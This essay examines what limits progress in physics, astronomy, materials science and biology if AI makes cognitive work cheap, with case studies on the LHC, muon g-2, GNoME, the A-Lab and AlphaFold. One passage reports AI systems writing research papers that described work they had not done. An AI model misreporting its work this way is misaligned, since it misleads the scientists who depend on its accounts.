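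The ATLAS collaboration, which runs one of the LHC's two largest detectors, achieved a gain of this size with real data. It was looking for Higgs bosons that appear together with a pair of top quarks and then decay into bottom quarks. Top quarks produced without a Higgs boson often come with bottom quarks too, so the background is very hard to remove. In 2021 ATLAS reported a search using collisions from 2015 to 2018. The expected significance, meaning the average if the Standard Model was right, was 2.7. In 2024 a new analysis of the same collisions raised the expected significance to 5.4 and the observed significance from 1.0 to 4.6.

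Doubling the expected significance would otherwise have required four times the data, which would have taken 12 more years to collect at the same rate. Part of the improvement came from using a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to sort the events. The rest came from identifying bottom quarks better, accepting more events and improving the model of the background. All of this was cognitive labour, and it took the physicists less than three years. If AI made such work cheap, physicists could reanalyse hundreds of other measurements in the same way. The gains would get smaller as each analysis came closer to using all the information in the data.

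Bunches of protons cross in the LHC up to 40 million times a second, but each large experiment can store data from only a few thousand of these crossings a second. Better software could improve the choice of which crossings to keep, but it cannot recover data that has already been discarded.

Analysis also can't find a particle that the collider never made. Making a heavy particle takes energy, and the LHC's collisions have had at most 13,600 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). A particle with a mass equivalent to 20,000 GeV would therefore produce no signal there, so an analysis that kept twice as much of the signal would still find nothing. The particle might still slightly change the behaviour of lighter ones, which physicists can measure at low energy. To notice the change, they need to know very accurately what the Standard Model predicts without the heavy particle.

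### The muon's magnetic moment

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet. In suitable units the strength of this magnet would be exactly 2, but short-lived particles that appear and vanish around the muon raise it by about 0.1%. Physicists call this excess the muon's magnetic anomaly. Any undiscovered particles may change it too.

The Fermilab laboratory near Chicago published its final measurement of the anomaly in June 2025. Its uncertainty was 127 parts per billion, better than the experiment's design goal of 140, according to CERN Courier. The prediction in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) has an uncertainty of about 530 parts per billion, four times as large.

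The muon's measured magnetic anomaly exceeds the prediction by 38 (in units of 10⁻¹¹), with a combined uncertainty of about 63, so the difference is not evidence of a new particle. Progress here is clearly limited by the calculation. A perfect measurement would reduce the combined uncertainty only to 62, but a prediction twice as accurate would reduce it to about 34.

The calculation has also changed much more than the measurement. The 2020 prediction was so far below the measured value that many physicists hoped they had found evidence of new particles. Most of the uncertainty in the prediction comes from the contribution of quarks and the particles made of them, which is extremely hard to calculate. One method derives it from experiments that collide electrons with positrons, but those experiments disagree with one another. The other uses supercomputers to simulate quarks on a grid of points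 in space and time. The 2025 prediction relies on the grid method for the largest part of this contribution, and it agrees with the measurement. Keshavarzi, in *Muon g-2 achieves record precision but theoretical tensions remain*, says the conflict between predictions has put any discovery on hold.

Cheap cognitive labour from AI might help by finding faster ways to run the simulations, or a mistake in one of the experiments that disagree. But the simulations would still need supercomputers, so computing power could still limit progress. And if nobody can find a mistake, physicists may have to measure those collisions again.

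Physicists also can't just train a neural network to guess the answer to a calculation. 4 gravitons' *Getting It Right vs Getting It Done* (2024) explains that such calculations are meant to test a known theory, so an answer is useless unless physicists know that it follows from the theory. Machine learning is safer where they can check the result. For example, MIT Physics describes theorists using it to simplify the long expressions that determine how particles scatter. A physicist can check the short version against the long one.

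AI systems still do badly at some computational research. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine of them 15 open problems in plasma physics, quantum computing, computational chemistry and materials science. Despite powerful computers and no time limit, the systems produced 135 papers, none of which met all the requirements of the scientists who had set the problems. About 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, most often because they described work that the system hadn't done. One of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but a calculation with invented steps would be useless for testing the Standard Model.

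### Too few hours on one telescope

Astronomers can't experiment on stars, so they depend on what their telescopes can observe and for how long. The James Webb Space Telescope observes in infrared light from an orbit 1.5 million kilometres away. Anyone can propose an observation, and committees of astronomers choose among the proposals once a year.

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which manages observations on the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), accepted 254 of 2,855 proposals in the latest completed round. Astronomers requested 99,782 hours and received 8,009, or about one hour in 12 (STScI, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, 2026). The first round, a few years earlier, attracted only 1,173 proposals (Universe Today, *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*). Better scheduling could add very few hours, because a year has only 8,760. STScI (2026) expects to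 offer at most 7,700 in the next round.

The ratio of 12 to 1 probably overstates the shortage. Astronomers don't pay for the hours they request, and a team that is rejected one year can submit the same idea the next. If AI makes proposals easier to write, the ratio may rise without telescope time becoming more valuable. Still, the telescope is nearly always busy, and reasoning can't replace an observation that nobody has made, such as the spectrum of a distant planet.

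Some Webb projects need no new observations. In the same round, 231 of the proposals were to analyse archived data or work on theory, and STScI approved 24 of them. These projects mainly need money to pay researchers. If AI did most of the work at very little cost, many of the other 207 could go ahead.

### Too much data from another

Nobody has to compete for hours in this way at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the whole visible sky every few nights and will return to each patch about 800 times in ten years. The survey began on 29 June 2026 (Department of Energy, *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie*, 2026). Astronomers expect it to have catalogued about 20 billion galaxies and 17 billion stars by 2036 (The Planetary Society, *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, making a 10-year time-lapse*). It will produce more data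 than all previous optical and infrared astronomy combined, according to a talk by the Rubin Observatory (2026).

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory's software sends out an alert whenever something in the sky moves or changes brightness. It sent 800,000 on 24 February, the first night of public alerts, and will eventually send up to seven million a night, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Launches Real-Time Discovery Machine*. An astronomer who spent ten seconds on each of seven million alerts would need about 2,400 eight-hour days to get through them.

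Astronomers therefore rely on programs called brokers to pick out the alerts they want. A British team spent more than a decade developing one of them, Lasair (Rubin UK, *Lasair ingests 800,000 Rubin alerts as public alerts stream begins*, 2026). But a broker can find only what people have programmed it to find. An AI system that could read the alerts more like an astronomer might notice a type of object that nobody had thought to specify. This is one of the clearest cases in physical science where more cognitive labour would lead directly to more discoveries, because the data already exist and nobody has looked at most of them.

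The next limit is telescope time. Astronomers usually need a spectrum to find out what kind of star exploded, but Rubin takes only images, so another telescope has to take the spectrum before the explosion fades. The Lifeboat Foundation describes a system that filters the alerts, requests observations from a network of telescopes and processes the results automatically. In a test, it led to the classification of four supernovae. If each spectrum takes half an hour, a hundred telescopes working ten hours a night could follow up 2,000 alerts, or 0.03% of seven million. Most alerts come from asteroids and ordinary variable stars and don't need a spectrum, but a better filter would soon find more good targets than the telescopes could observe.

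Studies of dark matter and dark energy often need only the shapes and positions of huge numbers of galaxies, so they depend less on follow-up observations. They are limited mainly by the length of the survey. Better software can extract more information from each image, but astronomers will still have to wait until 2036 to measure how a star has changed since 2027.

### Samples and machine time

Condensed matter physics studies how electrons and atoms behave together in solids and liquids. Its experiments can fit on a table, but good samples are often scarce. In 2011 Rafi Bistritzer and Allan MacDonald calculated that electrons would slow down dramatically in two stacked sheets of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, if one sheet was twisted by about 1.1 degrees relative to the other. It took until 2018 for Pablo Jarillo-Herrero's group at MIT to make good enough samples and discover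 that the samples could conduct electricity without resistance. Theorists soon had many explanations, but these are difficult to test because the angle has to be right to within about a tenth of a degree, and it varies across a single sample.

Such devices also need very pure boron nitride crystals to protect the graphene. For years, laboratories around the world got their best crystals from two researchers in Japan, Kenji Watanabe and Takashi Taniguchi, so many of those laboratories would have gained more from another supplier than from another theorist.

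Physicists who study solids with neutron beams compete for hours at a reactor or accelerator, much as astronomers compete for time on the Webb telescope. Some experiments also require another scarce resource, a crystal weighing a gram or more, which can take weeks to grow.

In plasma physics, the experimental machine usually limits how fast research moves. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a gas of charged particles at temperatures that can exceed 100 million degrees. A typical research tokamak can run a few dozen pulses on a good day, most lasting seconds, and it has to cool down and recharge between pulses. Physicists have perhaps a quarter of an hour to study one pulse before choosing the settings for the next. An AI system that analysed each pulse fully in that time could make the next one more informative, but the tokamak would still run only a few dozen pulses a day.

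Physicists can't answer some questions about fusion until new tokamaks are built. ITER, an international project in southern France, is meant to study plasma that fusion reactions keep hot, with little heating from outside. Under the schedule its managers proposed in 2024, it would not use the necessary fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, until 2039. Smaller private machines may reach some of the same conditions sooner, but they also have to be built first.

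## What limits chemistry and materials science?

Most materials scientists want a substance that does something useful, such as storing charge in a battery, and a new one has to get through five stages. Someone predicts that a crystal with a certain structure should exist. A chemist makes a sample (synthesis), and an instrument is used to find out what it actually contains (characterisation). The sample then goes through a performance test and, if it does well, the material has to be made by the tonne. With AI, the first stage now takes very little effort, but the other four still depend mostly on physical work.

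Predictions were already starting to outpace synthesis before the current AI systems existed. In *High Throughput Synthesis As an Enabling Capability for Materials and Interface Discovery*, Gregoire (2019) called synthesis a primary bottleneck because computers were predicting energy materials so quickly. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), predictions now outpace synthesis by orders of magnitude, and automated equipment for making samples hasn't changed the overall pace of discovery much.

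### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

To predict whether a compound is stable, physicists calculate its energy and compare it with the energies of other compounds made of the same elements. If some mixture of those other compounds has a lower energy, the compound will tend to break down into that mixture. If no mixture does, the compound is "on the hull", the set of lowest-energy compounds.

In November 2023, Google DeepMind published results from GNoME, a neural network that predicts the energies of candidate crystals. DeepMind checked the promising ones with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation, then trained the network on the results before the next round. At first the calculation confirmed fewer than 6% of the structures that GNoME picked, but after six rounds it confirmed more than 80%. These percentages measure how often the calculation agreed with GNoME, not how often the crystals would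 form in a furnace.

*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals that were stable compared with the materials in earlier databases. The paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), reports that 381,000 of them remain stable when the new crystals are also compared with one another. Decades of experiments had produced about 20,000 stable crystals, and earlier computer searches had raised the total to 48,000.

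Chemists working independently of GNoME had already made 736 of its stable structures, or about 0.2%. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so this isn't a success rate. The 736 show that GNoME's predictions can be right, but not that it led anyone to a new compound. Earlier predictions had a similar backlog. A note in *Beyond Structure* (2026) mentions more than 50,000 hypothetical compounds from computer surveys, of which chemists had made about 2%.

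In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) called GNoME an exciting advance but found "scant evidence" for the claims made about it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises their test as whether the proposed compounds are new, credible and useful all at once. Usefulness is the hardest of these to judge from a compound's structure. GNoME's developers identified 528 promising lithium conductors, which might be useful in solid batteries, but they only predicted that lithium would move easily through them.

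### Why predicted crystals fail to form

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* by trying to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, which takes minutes, and then held some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week. Eight of the compounds formed, two of them with a different structure from the one predicted. Three of the eight were already in the literature, and only three were new by the group's strict standard.

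The most common failures were samples that separated into several substances (11) and disordered samples (10). The databases list each element in its own positions in the crystal, but in a real sample two similar metals may share the same positions at random, and high temperatures favour this mixing. The disordered material often has different properties from the ordered one and may be an alloy that chemists have known for decades.

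Disorder can also be very hard to detect. Chemists usually identify a crystal by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays depends on how the atoms are arranged. Iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost equally, so in two of the Florida samples the lines that would reveal whether these metals were ordered have at most 0.04% of the strongest line's intensity. The group therefore can't tell whether it made the predicted compounds. Neutrons distinguish iron from cobalt much better, but chemists have to wait for time at a reactor or accelerator to use them.

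Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier tests by the groups of Gautier, Narayan and Prein, whose success rates differ enormously.

| Predicted compounds | Tried | Made | Made and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-understood chemical family (Gautier) | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Sulfides and selenides (Narayan) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Compounds from a database (Prein) | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Compounds from three databases (Florida) | 34 | 8 | 3 |

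Choosing targets well evidently matters a lot. The Florida group found that three checks would have helped: a low predicted chance of disorder, an energy below the hull in one particular database, and a simulation in which atomic vibrations didn't make the crystal unstable. Eleven of the 34 targets pass all three checks. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. With these checks, the group could have found the same eight compounds in about a third as many attempts, without any new quantum-mechanical calculations. A better literature search would also have caught the three known compounds before the group tried to make them.

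Better reasoning can do this for a laboratory with a fixed number of experiments. But the group worked out the checks after seeing the results, so the checks will probably do less well on new targets.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

If synthesis is the bottleneck, one answer is to let robots do it. A self-driving laboratory also lets software choose the next experiment. The best-known example in materials science is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes powders by heating other powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a loop with five steps:

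1. Researchers give the laboratory a target compound. Software trained on recipes from more than 24,000 publications finds similar known compounds and proposes up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature.
2. A robot weighs the powders, mixes them with ethanol and dries the mixture.
3. A robotic arm loads the samples into four furnaces, with up to eight in each. The furnaces warm up slowly and then hold their temperature for four hours, so a sample spends about seven hours there before it starts to cool.
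4. Another robot grinds the product and takes an eight-minute X-ray scan. Software compares the pattern with those of known and predicted crystals.
5. If the target makes up no more than half of the sample, the software works out which intermediate reactions got in the way and picks ingredients that should avoid them.

The loop repeats until the target forms or the software runs out of recipes. In its first campaign, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days. Berkeley Lab says the campaign used some of GNoME's calculations. The original paper claimed that the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, and two more with human help.

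### What the A-Lab really made

Chemists at Princeton and University College London examined the X-ray data for all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). About two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did. The chemists blamed unreliable automatic fitting of the patterns and predictions that ignore disorder.

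The A-Lab team replied in 2026 with a correction in *Nature* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They rechecked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, so the corrected result is 36 out of 57.

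Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The A-Lab team counts a target as made if a partly disordered version forms, whereas Leeman's group regards that as a different material. The corrected paper still shows that robots can test 353 recipes in 17 days with very little help, but it doesn't show how often they discover new compounds. People who repeat the figure of 41, as one review did as late as February 2026, overstate what the robots achieved.

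At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets every 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to try to make all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals. It could try the 528 possible lithium conductors in just over five months, if its robots could handle them. A chemist looking for a material for a particular use therefore has far fewer crystals to try than one who wants to make everything on the hull.

### Tireless robots and better choices

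A mobile robot completed 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a chemist. Working through the night accounts for a factor of about three, and handling many samples at once accounts for the remaining factor of about 13. The speedup doesn't depend on choosing the experiments well.

Yet the robot could not have succeeded without a good way to choose experiments. It was searching for a better catalyst for making hydrogen with light, and could vary ten quantities. Testing every combination of just three settings for each would mean 59,049 experiments and take the robot almost two years. Instead, a search algorithm used the results so far to choose each batch. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (Brown, Soni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot found catalysts six times as active as its first mixtures. Measuring how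 much of that improvement came from the algorithm would require running the same robot on randomly chosen experiments.

The A-Lab's first recipes produced 30 of its 36 compounds, and the software produced the other six by learning from failed attempts, which raised the success rate from 53% to 63%. This learning also saved experiments, because the software could often predict from earlier reactions that a recipe would fail. Software also generated the first recipes, so the gain from learning understates AI's contribution, but much of the success clearly depended on reliable robots and chemists' published recipes.

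Other laboratories report very different gains. The first three rows below come from Brown and colleagues and the last from Hebenstreit and colleagues.

| Laboratory | Speed compared with working by hand | What the search achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot (catalysts) | About 40 times | Six times the activity |
| ARES (carbon nanotubes) | Up to 100 times | Growth up to eight times as fast |
| AdaCarbon (carbon dioxide reactors) | 3 times | Better yield, from fewer than 40 experiments with six variables |
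| A robotic chemistry system (20 compounds that target nerves) | 1.7 times | None, since the list of compounds was fixed |

Brown and colleagues, who built AdaCarbon, warn that a single slow step can cancel most of the benefit of automation. Engineers can sometimes shorten such a step. One platform that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite reportedly cut a two-to-six-hour heating step to ten minutes. But slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make. Two of those targets formed only after people reground the powders and heated them to higher temperatures.

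More recent systems optimise for several goals at once. In 2025 the ARES group optimised both the yield and the diameter of its nanotubes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that Rainbow, a laboratory with four robotic modules, carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals to find ones that emit light efficiently and in a pure colour, at six target colours. These are advances, but the researchers started with types of material that chemists already knew how to make.

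It would be more useful to know how much faster a whole company finds materials it can sell. In a 2024 paper that appeared to answer this, a doctoral student at MIT claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI. MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data, so the claim should carry no weight.

### What the robots cannot yet do

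Self-driving laboratories work best where samples, procedures and instruments are standard, as DeBardeleben notes. Solids are harder to automate than liquids because powders clump and slurries can clog, while liquids flow through tubes and pipettes in much the same way. Brown and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why automation has spread more slowly in materials science than in biology and chemistry, where it now includes experiments on living cells. In the self-driving A-Lab, people still refill the powders and clean the sample holders.

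The A-Lab also avoids most unusual chemistry. It works in open air, and its designers excluded sulfides because they are hard to handle. Of 432 candidate compounds, 146 were predicted to survive in air, and the team chose 57 for which it could easily get the ingredients. Some materials need high pressure, and others have to grow slowly from a molten solvent or a vapour. The Florida group avoided both kinds of growth because they take so much trial and error. AI can suggest conditions to try, but published recipes often leave out important details, and perhaps nobody knows which ones matter.

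Performance tests can take much longer than synthesis. Suppose a battery cell takes an hour to charge and an hour to discharge. It completes 12 cycles a day, so a test of 1,000 cycles takes 83 days. A laboratory could test a thousand cells at once, but each round would still take 83 days. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat, but this may cause failures that would not happen in normal use.

Better analysis can shorten some of these tests. In 2019, Kristen Severson and colleagues predicted the lifetimes of commercial lithium-ion cells from their first 100 cycles, with an average error of about 9%. With two-hour cycles, that would cut each round from 83 days to about eight. But all their cells had the same chemistry, and they had trained their model on cells already run until they wore out, so researchers would first have to do the long tests for a new material.

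### From a gram to a tonne

A recipe that works in a small vessel may fail in a large one. A tank ten times as wide, long and deep holds 1,000 times as much mixture but has only 100 times as much wall. If the reaction gives off heat, each square centimetre of wall has to carry away ten times as much of it. If it can't, the mixture gets hotter and may form a different product.

The A-Lab makes a few grams of each powder. Rainbow has scaled up its syntheses 30-fold, but going from a gram to a tonne is a million-fold increase. Researchers can prepare by choosing a scalable method early. AdaCarbon, for example, switched from spreading films on a spinning surface to spraying them, which is easier to scale up. Simulations can also rule out some bad designs, but a company still has to build a pilot plant to find out what goes wrong.

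A material is also only one part of a device. John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported in 1980 that lithium cobalt oxide would make a good battery electrode, but Sony didn't sell a lithium-ion battery until 1991. For much of that time, developers lacked a safe material for the other electrode, which turned out to be carbon. An AI system might have suggested carbon years earlier, but Sony would still have had to build the cells, test them and set up a production line.

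## What limits laboratory biology?

Biologists often wait days or months for something to grow, while chemists may wait only hours for a furnace. Amodei names three limits on what AI could do in biology: experiments can go only as fast as the living things being studied, data rarely isolate the effect a biologist wants to study, and cells are extremely complicated. These limits make one another worse, because complicated cells take more experiments to understand, and each experiment is slow.

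### Waiting for things to grow

The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, but human cells divide only about once a day, as McCarty explains in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay. Most experiments in molecular biology also involve cloning, which takes up to a week. Researchers copy a piece of DNA, paste it into a loop of DNA and put the loop into living cells.

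Suppose one round of an experiment takes 14 days. The biologist spends three of them at a desk, analysing the last result and designing the next test. The other 11 go on bench work: seven on cloning, two on growing the altered cells and two on measuring them. Even if AI did the desk work instantly, the round would still take 11 days, so faster thinking could speed it up by a factor of at most 14/11, or about 1.27.

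Better thinking could speed up a project further if it made some rounds of experiments unnecessary. Ten rounds take 140 days today and would take 110 if thinking took no time. If AI also chose experiments so well that six rounds were enough, the project would take 66 days and go 2.1 times as fast as today. More than half of the time saved would come from running fewer rounds.

Biologists can also shorten the bench work. McCarty suggests growing DNA in faster-growing bacteria, such as *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh species that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or cloning without living cells. He thinks such changes could save a day or two per experiment. If thinking also took no time, saving two days at the bench would cut the 14-day round to nine days.

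Some of the waiting is for facilities, approvals and staff rather than for the biology itself. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up which says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system is AI drug design. To save time, the company built its own mouse facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The company's 24-hour figure can't apply to experiments in which the mice have to age first.

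### Noisy data and complicated cells

Suppose tumour cells contain more of a certain protein than healthy cells. The protein may drive the cancer, the cancer may raise the protein's level, or a poor oxygen supply may cause both. To find out which is true, a biologist has to change the amount of protein and see what happens, because measuring it in another thousand tumours won't settle the question. That experiment takes more days of lab work.

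Even then, the answer may be unclear. McCarty gives the example of Akt1, a gene for one of a family of proteins with overlapping jobs. When scientists deleted it in mice, about 40% died soon after birth, but the rest survived and looked entirely normal. A laboratory that deleted the gene in only three mice would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing three healthy animals and concluding that the gene didn't matter.

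Biologists have studied *E. coli* more than any other microbe, but they still don't know what hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes do. They also can't predict what will happen if three of the genes mutate together. There are about 14 billion ways to choose three genes, so nobody can test them all. Most instruments show a cell at only one moment, which makes it harder to work out rules that would let biologists predict the results without testing every combination.

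Experiments can also fail for reasons that no database records. McCarty quotes an example from Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory in London spent six months finding out that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. Rodriques thinks people will stay closely involved in experiments until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

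Sceptics conclude that AI can analyse biological data better but can't supply better data. Amodei replies that they are thinking of AI as a tool for data analysis, while he means a virtual biologist that would design experiments, direct people or robots to run them and invent new methods of measurement. This is a good answer to the complaint about data quality, because a virtual biologist could order an experiment that separates cause from effect, but a weaker answer to the problem of speed, because the cells in that experiment would still take time to grow.

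### Estimates for a whole biomedical project

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate how much general-purpose AI could speed up biomedical research. They divided research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to getting a paper published, and looked for measurements of how much AI and automation speed up each one. They found 20 measurements in 16 publications from the five years to March 2025.

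Most of the speed-up figures were either below 3 times or above 10 times for physical tasks and 50 times for cognitive ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues used the low group to estimate that current systems could make both kinds of task about twice as fast. They used the high group to set the maximum speed-up from future systems in their scenarios, at 25 times for physical tasks and 100 times for cognitive tasks. The table applies these figures to the 36-month project described earlier, which has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the 12 physical months are biological waiting, which is fixed.

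| Project length in months | Physical work as now | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as now | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Cheap cognitive labour without better robots would therefore cut the project to 12.2 months, about a third of its present length. This speedup is much larger than the 1.27 times in the 14-day example, mainly because cognitive work is two-thirds of this project but only a fifth of the 14 days. The project runs from the first reading to the published paper, while the 14 days cover only one round of experiments.

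The cognitive months also include time spent waiting for ethics committees and reviewers. Suppose this waiting takes six of the 24 months and doesn't get shorter. Then making the rest of the cognitive work 100 times faster would cut the project to 18.2 months, making it only about twice as fast.

The evidence behind the 25 and the 100 is weak. Many of the figures come from developers or companies, and most cover a single task. A claim that a cloud laboratory produces data 90 times faster is based on the laboratory's own records, and another of about 100 times is based on one doctoral student's anecdote. The AI system PaperQA2 wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, which human editors say would take them 10 to 40 hours. But biologists read the literature to decide what to do next, and they would still have to make that decision after reading such an article.

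In one protein-engineering project, the projected speed-up was much larger than the measured one. The project took six months, including shipping delays, and similar projects usually take six to 12, so it was at most twice as fast. Its developers suggested that continuous operation could cut the time to one or two weeks. Hebenstreit and colleagues convert this to a speed-up of roughly 15 to 50 times, but acknowledge that published figures are probably optimistic and that speeding up one task does not necessarily shorten the whole project.

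They also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, each of whom had led a project published in a leading journal. The projects had taken 72 months on average, and 73% of that time went on cognitive tasks. All seven who rated experimental design thought a 100-fold speed-up was an overestimate, and seven of the eight thought the same about forming hypotheses. Seven of the eight also considered a 25-fold speed-up too high for running experiments. The researchers had fewer doubts about paperwork. Four of seven found a 100-fold speed-up plausible for ethics approval, as did four of eight for writing papers.

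Eight people can't represent a field. These eight are more reliable about how long their own experiments took than about how good future AI will be at forming hypotheses, which they have no special knowledge of. One experiment required taking blood from 200 people, and another required measuring an effect three months after an intervention. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately, and six called it a major or crucial limit.

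### What AlphaFold changed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment takes months to years and may cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In a long-running contest to predict unpublished structures, the winners' average score rarely passed 40 out of 100 before 2018. AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, and its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results. DeepMind released 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

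AlphaFold apparently replaced one of the slowest steps in biology, determining a protein's structure, but only because biologists had already done that step many times. They have solved about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, and AlphaFold learned from those available when DeepMind trained it. At $100,000 each, reproducing the whole collection would cost $13 billion. In the review *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), the program's developers thank the many scientists who contributed to the training data. An equally clever program would have failed without their work, and few other problems in biology have such a large archive of correct answers.

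Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept solving protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold became available, and that most of this work was on new projects rather than unfinished old ones. This may be partly because structural biologists like doing what they are trained to do, but the predictions also have shortcomings. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need the shape it takes when a drug is attached.

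Structural biologists now use AlphaFold's predictions to help with experiments. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work out the protein's structure from the resulting pattern, which is much easier if they can start from a similar structure. For proteins that resembled nothing in the database, the share of X-ray structures solved this way was just under half before AlphaFold and rose by 21 percentage points after it.

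To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that got their first structure from AlphaFold. The number of papers on the second group, excluding papers about structures, rose by 16 to 25% relative to the first. By 2024 the gap was more than 35%, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). This is good evidence that missing structures had held some research back, but it doesn't show that biology as a whole sped up by 16 to 25%, because scientists may have switched to the newly predicted proteins from the others.

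Andrea Pauli's group knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold saved them a search by giving them the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. They guessed that Tmem81 joined two other sperm proteins to form a complex that binds to Bouncer, but they still had to run more experiments to check.

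*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found a similar change of direction within structural biology. The share of experimental structures showing novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold 2 the fall stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold 2 and in proteins for which it made high-confidence predictions.

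Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) report a larger figure in *Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than a comparison group in structural biology, but published only 2.5% more papers. The Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* describes the study as an independent assessment supported by Google DeepMind.

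A rise of 45% or more among users could be consistent with the flat total in Hill and Stein. Sun and colleagues report that only about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold 2. If those researchers had become 47% more productive, the total would have risen by about 7%, which normal variation could easily hide. The users may also have been more productive to begin with. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but they still call their results associations.

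The evidence that AlphaFold 2 has affected medicine is mixed so far. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2 as papers in the comparison group, although individual researchers who used it saw no increase in such citations. Those researchers were 9.3% more likely to publish work related to disease. But Hill and Stein found no increase in experiments testing whether possible drugs bind to proteins with newly predicted structures. Their data are noisy and leave out much of companies' private work. They think more basic research may have to come first, because a drug company needs to know that a protein matters in a disease before it has a reason to study the protein's shape.

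### Tracing the wiring of a brain

In one area of biology, mapping a brain's wiring, the expensive step was desk work. Neuroscientists photograph the brain layer by layer with an electron microscope and then follow every nerve cell through the stack of images. Software does the first tracing, but it sometimes joins two cells into one or loses a branch. People then have to find and correct these mistakes, a step called proofreading.

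Proofreading the map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system took 29 experts three years, an estimated 44 person-years of work (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*). Laboratories around the world, central teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers proofread the map of a female fly's brain (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). By September 2024, people had made 1,046,656 corrections to a map of part of a mouse's visual cortex (*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*), and many cells were still incomplete. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) call proofreading the dominant cost in producing such maps (*Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*).

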